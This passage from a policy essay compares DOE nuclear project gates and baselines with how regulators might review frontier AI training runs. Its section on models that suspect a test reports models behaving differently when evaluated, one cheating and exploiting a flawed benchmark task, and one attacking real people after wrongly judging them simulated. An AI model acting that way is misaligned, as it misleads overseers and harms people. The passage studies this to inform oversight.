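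Other officials provide some balance. A Chief of Nuclear Safety must concur with the safety strategy for civilian projects, but the equivalent official for defence projects only has to give written advice. A Central Technical Authority, a senior official responsible for nuclear safety policy, must agree to any exemption from the Order for nuclear facilities. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) also requires the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments to evaluate how well DOE managers and contractors handle safety and security, including in nuclear design and construction. DOE can use these evaluations to find out whether its ordinary safety reviewers are doing their job.

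### Safety cases for AI

The closest AI equivalent of DOE's nuclear safety analysis is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The developer makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model. Its main claim might be that this use won't give anyone substantial help in making a biological weapon. One supporting claim could be that the model can't supply the difficult steps, with evidence from tests in which biologists tried to get help from it. If the model can supply them, the company would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, with evidence from experts who tried to break them. Either way, it would need a claim about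 theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

A reviewer looks for the weakest part of the evidence. Perhaps the biologists had only two days for their work, or the company tested the safeguards on an earlier version of the model. This is harder than going through a checklist, but a checklist might omit the particular way this model could be dangerous.

Writing the case in stages, as DOE does, would suit training runs. The version submitted before training would contain forecasts based on smaller models and evidence about security. Tests of checkpoints would replace the forecasts as the run went on. The company would complete the case before internal deployment, and a readiness review would check practical matters, such as whether the monitoring works and whether staff on duty can shut the model down. That review would have to come earlier than DOE's, which comes at CD-4, because staff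 may be able to use the model before training ends.

There are three important differences from the nuclear case.

Before a plant is built, nuclear engineers can list the hazardous material it will hold, and they understand how that material behaves. An AI developer has to discover much of the hazard by testing. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, that is only weak evidence that nobody could, and it is weaker still if the model can detect the test.

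Second, a plant changes slowly, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days. A safety case for AI should therefore name the exact model, tools, safeguards and users it covers, and lapse if any of them changes significantly.

Third, DOE has settled standards. Each nuclear project keeps a "code of record", the set of requirements that applied when DOE accepted the design. DOE adds new requirements during design only if they would substantially improve protection and the improvement justifies the cost. That rule protects builders from constant redesign, but it would be too conservative for AI, where a test can become obsolete during a single run. A regulator could define the harms and acceptable levels of risk in advance and let evaluators use better tests as they appear.

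### Less review for good performers

The head of a DOE programme office can take over approval of the gates, and its support office can take over most of the central office's work, if the Deputy Secretary agrees. To qualify, the programme office needs more than five active projects past CD-2, a support office whose procedures the central office has validated, and the 90 percent success record described earlier, measured as a three-year rolling average.

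The exempt office must still report every month and submit its gate documents, and the independent cost reviews and estimates continue, so the central office can check whether the exempt office's record is still good. The Deputy Secretary can keep control of prominent projects, must withdraw the exemption if the office stops qualifying, and can withdraw it at any time for other reasons. The exemption is not available for defence nuclear facilities.

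The newer form of relief delegates project authority to the contractors who run DOE's laboratories. Contractors don't need a fixed success rate to receive it, but they should have a record of success before taking on projects above $300 million. Whatever the 2026 Order means by project authority, DOE's Office of Science had already let some laboratory directors approve gates. GAO reported that in April 2025, following a memorandum from the Secretary of Energy, the office gave them this power over 20 projects. These include a $150 million supercomputer project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a $272 million accelerator upgrade at Oak Ridge.

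The office withheld the power for eight other projects. Its reasons included staff shortages, poor performance, unsettled scope, technical complexity and nuclear hazards. The same reasons would be a reasonable starting list for AI.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that maintains nuclear weapons, refused to delegate any approvals in this way. Its lawyers advised that the Project Management Executive carries out inherently governmental functions, which only federal employees may perform. Science officials replied, in effect, that laboratory directors were already reviewing the same documents and that a second approval duplicated their work. But the two approvals differ because the laboratory director works for the contractor and the federal official doesn't.

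DOE had set no measures for judging whether delegation saved money or caused problems. It has now promised GAO that it will compare streamlined and ordinary projects by September 2027.

### Would a trusted-developer route work?

An AI regulator might want to give careful developers faster approval, but DOE's numerical test would not work well for identifying them. Developers complete few frontier runs, and serious accidents should be rare.

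Suppose each run independently had the same probability *p* of a serious safety failure. The chance of ten runs in a row without one would be:

(1 − *p*)^10

If *p* were 26 percent, the chance of ten clean runs would still be about 5 percent. Ten clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in four with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at that confidence would take about 300 clean runs. Even this calculation favors the developer, because the next model will usually be more capable than the ones in the record.

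Cost overruns are common and easy to measure, so DOE can learn something from a few years of projects. The best AI equivalent might be the accuracy of a developer's forecasts. Before each run, the developer would predict the model's scores on dangerous-capability tests, and the regulator would later count how often the results fell within an agreed margin. The measure would have to penalise errors in both directions, because DOE's test counts only overruns, which lets an office improve its record by setting generous baselines, and a developer could do the same by always forecasting high scores.

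A developer with a good forecasting record, prompt incident reports and no unexplained differences between its own test results and outsiders' could get shorter reviews and less paperwork. It should still have to take the safety tests, for the same reason that DOE keeps its nuclear requirements in force for exempt offices. The regulator would need to withdraw the privilege much faster than DOE does. A DOE office that loses its exemption has six months to comply with the full Order, and a developer could complete most of a frontier run in that time.

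### Who could review a training run

The obvious candidate to check the evidence in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating frontier models. It was recently renamed CAISSI, but most published discussion uses the old name. NIST, its parent institute, describes its job in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

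The US center for AI safety has very little money for checking evidence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on compute and infrastructure roughly every two hours.

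Estimates of what CAISI needs are much higher. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish it in law, suggested close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded version would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Its plan includes secure computing facilities, which evaluators may well need. Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models each hacked other organisations' systems during testing over the summer. Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues that AI systems are advancing faster than the capacity to check them. He now runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in better checking tools,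 but the budget figures support his argument.

Independence is a further problem. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November. ABC News cites two former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of this arrangement think it could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes.

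An earlier sign of such pressure was a letter the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI did not stop publishing altogether. NIST has since posted material on a Chinese model released in August, a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. But a regulator that could publish unfavourable results only about foreign models would be of little use at a gate for American models.

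CAISI's remit also gives it conflicting jobs. It is the industry's main contact in government, and it is supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. DOE's central project office has no comparable duty to promote the projects it reviews. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the 2026 decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that political advisers and business leaders had more influence.

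The UK AI Security Institute has roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million in funding. It also works on the right problem. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes its new technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Because the institute is independent of the White House, it would provide a useful second opinion on an American model. But it can't replace an American regulator, because Washington couldn't direct its work or make it answer to Congress.

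Private organisations could supply more people, but their usual business model is a poor fit for gates because an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators that the companies select.

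Access on the developer's terms can also limit what the public learns. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, worked with early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit, because it had no right or duty to disclose what it found.

A newer technique solves part of the access problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without either side revealing its secrets. Both organisations approved the testing code, and the hardware proved that it was running that code. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights then entered a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This prevented Google from training its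 model on the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

However, AVERI's report went to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The regulator would have to receive the report directly at a gate. The method is also better at protecting a fixed set of questions than at supporting open-ended investigation, in which evaluators change their approach after seeing how the model behaves.

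Any reviewer would come into conflict with developers over how long reviews take. DOE gives its central office 10 days to review the statement of need for a project below $1 billion, and 25 days for a larger one. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a 10-day pause would cost $48 million. A developer could reduce this cost by using the chips for other work, and evaluators could test one checkpoint while training continued towards the next. But the developer would still have a strong incentive to press for a quick answer, and under voluntary agreements CAISI has to negotiate how long it gets for testing.

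DOE's arrangement for hiring external reviewers could help with several of these problems. Developers would pay fees to the regulator, which would choose a private evaluator and set the questions. The evaluator would get the same access as the developer's own testers and deliver its full report to the regulator. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar system, in which a clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and fund their work. A small agency could then supervise far more testing than it could do itself, but it would still need staff who can recognise a poor evaluation. DOE's projects suffered in the 1990s partly because it had too few people able to oversee its contractors, and an AI regulator with 40 employees could easily have the same problem.

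## Fixing a plan in advance and acting when it is breached

Reviewers can tell that a project has gone wrong only if somebody wrote down beforehand what it should achieve. DOE records this at CD-2 in the performance baseline, which sets the total project cost, the month and year of completion, the scope and the minimum key performance parameters. Scope covers quantities and sizes, such as the floor area of a laboratory. A key performance parameter might be the energy of an accelerator's beam or the volume of waste a plant can treat per day.

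The Department of Energy treats the baseline, unlike earlier estimates, as its commitment to Congress. The baseline cost includes a contingency for risks, so some things can go wrong without causing a breach. Officials can approve a new baseline later, but at CD-4 they still compare the finished project with the original baseline.

### How much DOE must know first

Before CD-2, the design of the more hazardous nuclear facilities must be 90 percent complete, whereas 2 or 3 percent was common in the 1990s. Independent reviewers must also have examined the final drawings and assessed whether people could build and operate the plant.

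Other projects need 70 to 90 percent confidence of staying within the baseline, so the team estimates what the risks might cost and sets aside enough contingency to reach, say, 80 percent. Even if everyone estimated honestly, one in five projects at that level would exceed the baseline. A breach therefore doesn't prove bad management, but DOE needs a procedure for dealing with it.

Major and first-of-a-kind projects also must move from technology readiness level 4 at CD-1 to level 7 at CD-2. For a new process that separates radioactive waste, that means going from a laboratory bench to a full-scale prototype. A team from outside the project assigns the levels. If a critical technology in a major project changes significantly after CD-2, the project needs another readiness assessment before construction.

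Level 7 is hard to apply to a frontier training run because the only full-scale prototype of a new model is the model itself. Developers can test their methods on small models, which is roughly level 4. The previous frontier model is a better prototype, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, that model may be several times too small.

The scale fits the controls around the model better than the model itself. Before a new run starts, a developer can test its monitoring system, shutdown procedure and protections against theft on an existing frontier model. A regulator could reasonably require level 7 for these controls.

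### The deviation rule

A deviation occurs when a project can't meet its approved cost, completion date, scope or performance. The Federal Project Director must notify management as soon as a deviation looks likely. To provide early warning, the contractor and the Director each forecast the final cost every month, and the central project office rates the project green, yellow or red against its current baseline.

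When a project is going to breach its baseline, DOE takes these steps:

1. The programme office analyses the root causes and writes a plan to correct them.
2. The central office checks whether the corrections deal with those causes.
3. The approving official decides explicitly whether to terminate the project or give it a new baseline. The Project Management Executive can also ask for a new comparison of alternatives.
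4. If the project continues, reviewers validate the new baseline, and the central office later checks whether the corrections worked.

The explicit decision is probably the most useful part of this rule. Large projects easily continue by default because only stopping them takes a decision. Under this rule, an official who has been given an explanation of the failure must sign for either stopping or continuing.

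The Deputy Secretary must approve the new baseline if the cost has grown by more than $250 million or 50 percent of the original figure, whichever is less. The limit is $100 million for a $200 million project and $250 million, or 12.5 percent, for a $2 billion project. Increases are cumulative, so three increases of $100 million would exceed the limit. The Deputy Secretary must also approve any change in performance that affects whether the project can meet its original need, whatever the change costs. Under Secretaries approve smaller changes and can delegate that power only as far as the head of a programme office. A delay of more than 12 months requires a notification to the Deputy Secretary but doesn't by itself require the Deputy Secretary's approval.

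The office that sponsors the project is responsible for the root-cause analysis, even though the analysis is supposed to be independent and objective. The rule also doesn't require work to stop while officials decide. That may be tolerable for a building that takes six years, but a seven-month training run could finish before anyone had completed the analysis. An AI version would need an automatic pause, or a compute limit that the developer couldn't exceed without a decision.

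DOE also doesn't require validation of a new baseline when a project will cost less, finish earlier or deliver substantially more than planned. A safety regulator would have to require it when a model advances faster than planned. If a model reaches its predicted abilities after using half its compute, the forecast was wrong, and the second half of the run will produce abilities nobody has assessed.

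### What a training run's baseline could contain

DOE's cost and completion date would matter much less to an AI regulator than to the company paying for the run. A safety baseline might look more like this:

| Item | What the developer commits to | What counts as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A maximum for pretraining and another for post-training | Any use above either maximum |
| Data | The main sources, and any material it will exclude | Adding an excluded or undeclared source |
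| Security | Specified protections for the weights | Failure of a protection, or unauthorised access |
| Loss | A forecast curve for the whole run, with a margin | A result outside the margin in either direction |
| Capabilities | Forecast scores on dangerous-capability tests, with upper limits for some | A score above a limit, or a much faster rise than forecast |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, since data centres already keep records of what their chips are doing. Data is harder because nobody can read trillions of words, and the filters that remove dangerous material make mistakes. Security needs stricter treatment than DOE's choice between termination and a new baseline, because a new plan won't recover weights that somebody has copied.

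The regulator would also have to be careful about how many limits it set. Suppose a developer faces 20 capability tests and is 90 percent confident of staying below the limit on each. If the results were independent, the chance of exceeding at least one limit would be:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

Real test results are correlated, so the true figure would be lower. But a regulator that treated every miss as a full deviation could end up investigating most runs, including many harmless ones, and its staff might start to approve new baselines routinely. It would do better to set a few hard limits tied to specific harms and count the other misses in the developer's forecasting record.

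### Predicting the loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It falls fairly regularly as models and datasets grow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the pattern with this formula, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

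Consider a model with 2 trillion weights and 42 trillion tokens of training data. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run would use about 5×10^26 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The predicted loss is:

1.69 + 0.027 + 0.063 = 1.78

A run with a tenth of the compute might train a model with 630 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.82. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by only about 2 percent, which raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from about 16 percent to 17 percent. People using the two models would probably notice a much larger difference than that.

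The prediction also depends heavily on the formula's constants. Researchers at Epoch AI later reconstructed the data from these experiments and refitted the formula. Their constants give a predicted loss of 1.86 for the larger run. The gap between the two predictions is more than twice the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. The models in the original experiments had at most about 16 billion weights, so using either set of constants for a model with 2 trillion means extrapolating far beyond the data.

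A regulator therefore couldn't use a published formula to check a developer's forecast. The developer would have to fit a curve to its own smaller runs that used similar data and methods, and submit those runs as evidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting such a curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Once training starts, a loss well above the forecast suggests a fault. A loss well below it might mean that the developer has found a better algorithm, changed the data or accidentally trained on test material. Any of these would be worth investigating, so a loss forecast belongs in the baseline even though it is a poor guide to danger.

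### From loss to dangerous capabilities

Performance on downstream tasks, which test useful abilities such as answering questions or writing code, is much harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, analysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

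*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) is more encouraging. Its formula, which uses training compute and the amount of text supplied with each question, accurately predicted performance for the versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. But those models are small and old, and a frontier regulator would have to predict much further from the available data.

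*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of one formula for all tasks, because some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The network extrapolates from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard type of scaling law. It also worked on families of models it was not trained on.

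This method would suit staged approval because a developer could update the forecast at every checkpoint. But a low average error doesn't rule out a large error on one dangerous task, which is what a regulator mainly needs to avoid. A model might also score close to zero on that task for most of the run, which would leave very little of a trend to extrapolate.

A run can follow its loss curve and still produce a more dangerous model than anyone planned, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns difficult laboratory work with viruses, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This lowers the overall loss by 0.00002, which nobody would notice on the curve.

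A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. If a cyberattack needs 30 successful steps, a model that completes each with 90 percent reliability succeeds about 4 percent of the time, while one with 97 percent reliability succeeds about 40 percent of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't correct its mistakes, but the same effect appears in more realistic cases.

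*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which post-training brought out hidden abilities and left large differences between models trained with similar compute. A forecast made from the pretraining loss can't account for a post-training method that the developer hasn't chosen yet. If the developer later changes that method, the regulator should ask for a new capability forecast even if compute and loss match the plan.

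Based on this evidence, I would use a loss forecast to look for faults, but I would not skip a test because of any capability forecast.

 

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a magnet's field strength does not depend on whether an inspector is measuring it. The score that a regulator compares with the baseline could therefore be misleading.

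Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not what it is able to do. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months.

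A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on how often behaviour changes is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. The models worked on long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations than in real use, though one might expect the reverse.

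The gaps were largest in models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A regulator could therefore get a misleadingly bad result as well as a misleadingly good one.

A smaller experiment points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent.

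These results are tentative and come from one environment, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to show an effect. They may also be compatible with the OpenAI study, since the added line hinted at the purpose of the test. A regulator might worry more that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the purpose-built environments but exploited a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark, so a baseline that relied on the purpose-built tests would have made the model look more honest than it was.

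A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also be wrong, with real consequences. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

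Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right for a gate, because models now mention that they might be in a test so often that a developer could otherwise dismiss almost any bad result. A good result deserves less weight than a bad one, especially if the test was easy to recognise.

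Developers can add evidence from outside formal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal deployment, simulating deployment, and running audits in which people actively look for problems. A baseline could specify several of these methods in advance. It could also record how much the behavior of the developer's previous model differed between tests and real use, which would help reviewers judge how much to trust the new scores.

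It would be a mistake to set a maximum for how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. A developer could meet that limit by training the model not to mention it, and evaluators would lose one of their few ways of noticing that the model suspects it is being tested.

### What counts as one run

A baseline also needs a clear boundary, and training runs have much less definite boundaries than DOE projects. DOE defines a project's scope as all the work needed for a complete and usable asset, and it includes in the project's cost any operating activities that take place solely to support the project.

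Reinforcement learning is one reason a baseline for a training run is hard to define. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, which a limit would miss if it counted only the compute used to adjust the weights. Developers can also keep adding problems for months and release several versions along the way. The baseline would need to include all this compute and specify when the run ends.

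Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", causes a different difficulty. Suppose the teacher is the 2-trillion-weight model from the earlier example, and it generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion weights. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so generating these tokens takes about 2×10^25 FLOP. Training the student takes about 3×10^24. The student's training run is less than 1 percent of the size of the teacher's training run, but the student may acquire many of the teacher's abilities.

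Developers can also start from an older model. A company that wanted to avoid a limit could divide a run of 5×10^26 FLOP into five runs of 10^26, each starting from the previous run's weights. Each run would look small on its own, but the final model could be the same.

Some abilities depend on compute used after training. If a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a working software exploit, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. An attacker can often check automatically which attempt worked. Many models also do better when they have longer to reason. A capability limit in the baseline therefore means little unless it also states how many attempts, how much reasoning and which tools the testers will allow.

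DOE has dealt with a simpler version of the splitting problem. It encourages programme offices to split large projects into phases before CD-2, ideally with no more than four years between CD-3 and completion, because shorter and simpler projects are more likely to succeed. But it treats splitting a project after CD-2 as a deviation, even if the new project won't start until later. Without that rule, an office could keep a troubled project on budget by moving unfinished work into a new one.

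The rule for approved baselines would apply to AI almost unchanged. If a developer stopped at its compute limit and started a "new" run from the final checkpoint, the regulator would treat this as a deviation from the first baseline. DOE also encourages splitting projects before a baseline is approved, since dividing a construction programme into separate buildings can reduce the risk of each one. That advice would not carry over to AI, because splitting a training run does not make the final model safer.

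A regulator could instead add up all the compute that contributed to a model, including earlier runs and the generation of its training data. DOE's test of whether an activity "solely" supports the project would be too narrow, because a teacher model, which generates training data for the new one, usually has other users. But if the regulator counted every ancestor and teacher in full, even a small, harmless model would eventually exceed any fixed limit, because new models learn so much from old ones. Laws with compute thresholds face the same problem.

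The total might therefore work best as a way to choose which models to examine, and the regulator could then use capability tests to decide what happens next. A small student model of a dangerous teacher would need testing before its developer could use it, even if its own training had used little compute. If it had not acquired the teacher's dangerous abilities, the regulator could approve it quickly.

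## How well the process has controlled DOE projects

Large parts of DOE's contract and project management are still on GAO's high-risk list, 26 years after the first Order 413.3.

The record differs a lot between offices. GAO first removed the Office of Science, which builds accelerators and other research facilities, from its High-Risk List. It narrowed the listing again in 2013 because smaller projects at other offices had improved, according to GAO's *Project Management* (2018). Only the major projects of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old weapons sites, remained. In GAO's latest rating, in February 2025, NNSA fully met one of the five criteria for leaving the list, leadership commitment, and partially met the other four.

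### Nuclear-security projects

The latest figures on NNSA's large projects come from GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), which compares June 2025 forecasts with DOE's original baselines for the 16 projects of at least $100 million that had passed CD-2 and CD-3. Together, the projects were forecast to exceed their $14.2 billion budget by $4.8 billion, or about 34 percent, and to finish a combined 30 years late. In 2023, the totals for a slightly different set of projects were $2.1 billion and 9 years.

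GAO reached the figure of 30 years by adding up delays on projects that run at the same time. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee contribute about 12 of those years, although the facility as a whole is about six years late. The two buildings also account for almost 80 percent of the extra cost.

The other projects have not done well either. NNSA aims to complete 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their cost baselines, but GAO found that nine of the 16 were more than 20 percent over. One of the cheapest, a $108 million project to install equipment that dries recovered uranium, had almost doubled in cost, so size alone doesn't explain the overruns. Six projects were still on their original baselines, but NNSA was already revising three of those, and the other three projects were too new to judge.

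These figures also leave out cost increases that occur before a project has a baseline. The Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility, which will make the cores of nuclear weapons, had a preliminary range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. GAO reported in July 2026 that NNSA's budget request for 2027 put the cost at up to $25 billion. That increase is nearly three times the official overrun for all 16 projects, but it is excluded because the plant has no baseline yet. The estimate for a lithium plant in Tennessee has similarly risen from at most $1.5 billion to possibly more than $6 billion.

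DOE has loosened its rules for the plutonium plant too. A revised tailoring strategy lets NNSA set the baseline when the design is 60 percent complete, instead of the usual 90, and start construction before there is a baseline. The contractor has been so late with its design packages that the design may be close to 90 percent complete anyway.

Some large projects aren't included in the statistics. For example, NNSA is expanding its Kansas City site at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion through a series of lease-to-own agreements. Private companies put up the buildings and NNSA acquires them later, so the expansion isn't a capital asset project under the Order.

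### Cleanup and science

The cleanup office has 33 active projects with a combined estimate of about $44 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The eight most expensive have grown by more than $2 billion since 2022.

At CD-0, the statement of need must not propose a solution. GAO read 21 of the office's statements for large projects and found that 11 of them did. One, for a project at Oak Ridge, proposed "a new mercury treatment facility". Officials saw no problem with this, since they compare alternatives later. But GAO found cases in which the office had failed to consider or pursue cheaper options because it had settled on a preferred solution at the start. At the Idaho National Laboratory, the office passed over a cheaper and technically sound treatment for one type of waste because of an existing agreement with regulators. It spent years on another method, which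 it eventually judged suboptimal and suspended.

The choice of solution can matter far more than how well DOE builds it. GAO estimates that DOE could save up to $210 billion at the Hanford site in Washington State by setting its remaining low-activity waste in grout, a cement-like material. Discipline after CD-2 could not save that much. DOE has a gate for choosing between alternatives, but it does little if the office has already made the choice.

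The Office of Science's better record is hard to credit to the Order, because the office has been generally exempt from it since 2011. Officials say they follow its principles anyway, and they still report project data in the same way. So the office with the best record uses gates without being strictly bound by the rules on them. Its projects are also different, since few of them process plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the laboratories usually want to use the machines they build. The better results probably reflect both the management and the type of project, and the available figures can't separate the two.

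### The Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility

After the Cold War, the United States had more plutonium than it needed for weapons. DOE started the Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility, or MOX, in 1997 to turn some of the surplus into fuel for commercial reactors. The plutonium left in used reactor fuel is hard to make into a weapon.

VOA puts the 2004 construction estimate at $1.4 billion. By 2007, when DOE approved the baseline and construction began at Savannah River, the estimate had risen to $4.8 billion, with completion due in September 2016. According to GAO's *Plutonium Disposition Program* (2014), DOE approved that baseline before the design was complete, and critical components later cost an average of 60 percent more than estimated.

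The baseline and construction gates therefore let through the mistake that the 2000 reforms were meant to prevent, and nobody caught it for several years. An independent analysis found that NNSA's project staff had missed early signs of trouble because they had little project management experience. NNSA began to recognise the problems only after it strengthened its oversight in late 2010 and 2011, partly by moving the project to a new office specialising in construction management. By 2012 NNSA had spent $3.4 billion, and the contractor wanted about $4 billion more (GAO's *MOX Fuel Fabrication Facility* (2017)).

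Stopping the project took DOE more than five years:

- In April 2013, DOE proposed slowing the work while it looked at alternatives.
- In April 2014, it identified a cheaper method, which was to dilute the plutonium with inert material and bury it.
- In February 2016, it proposed termination. In August, it estimated that MOX would cost $17.2 billion and take until 2048.
- Congress kept funding construction. In December 2017, it passed a law that let DOE stop only if, among other conditions, the alternative would cost less than half as much over its whole life.
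- On 10 May 2018, Energy Secretary Rick Perry used that provision, as Clements (2018), in *U.S. Department of Energy takes steps to halt construction*, reported. Perry certified a cost of $19.9 billion for dilution, against $49.4 billion for MOX.
- South Carolina challenged the decision in court. After the project's supporters lost a legal battle, NNSA ended the contract with a letter dated 10 October 2018 (Gardner (2018), in *Trump administration kills contract for plutonium-to-fuel plant*).

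The test in the 2017 law strongly favored MOX. With MOX at $49.4 billion, an alternative costing $25 billion would have failed the test, and DOE would have had to continue with MOX even though it cost $24 billion more.

While this went on, the two sides couldn't agree on how much of the plant existed. DOE said it was about 30 percent complete and the contractor said 74 percent. Both used the same formula and the same figure for the value of the work done:

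share complete = $4.9 billion ÷ total budget

To calculate how complete the plant was, DOE used a total budget of $16.7 billion, while the contractor used $6.6 billion, its own 2012 estimate, which GAO considered unreliable. Under the contractor's newer estimate, from 2016, the plant was about 56 percent complete. Being three-quarters finished is a persuasive reason to continue a project, but the plant was that far along only under the old budget. GAO also found that the contractor had placed 91 percent of the concrete but had not finished installing any of the electrical cable.

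NNSA had spent nearly $6 billion by the time it terminated the project, so roughly $2.5 billion was spent after 2012, when the size of the problem was becoming clear. GAO credits the termination with saving about $13 billion, but according to Exchange Monitor, that figure is NNSA's estimate of what finishing the plant would have cost. It doesn't appear to subtract the cost of diluting the plutonium instead. NNSA is reusing the unfinished building for the Savannah River plutonium plant, so some of the $6 billion may not have been wasted.

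### The Uranium Processing Facility

The Y-12 site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Some of this work takes place in Building 9212, which dates from 1945 and does not meet modern nuclear safety codes. In 2004, NNSA began planning a single facility to replace Building 9212 and three others. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) gives the history of the estimates:

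| Date | Estimated cost ($ billion) | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| 2004 | 1.1 | Planning begins |
| 2007 | 1.4–3.5 | NNSA updates the preliminary range |
| 2010 | 4.2–6.5 | NNSA revises the range |
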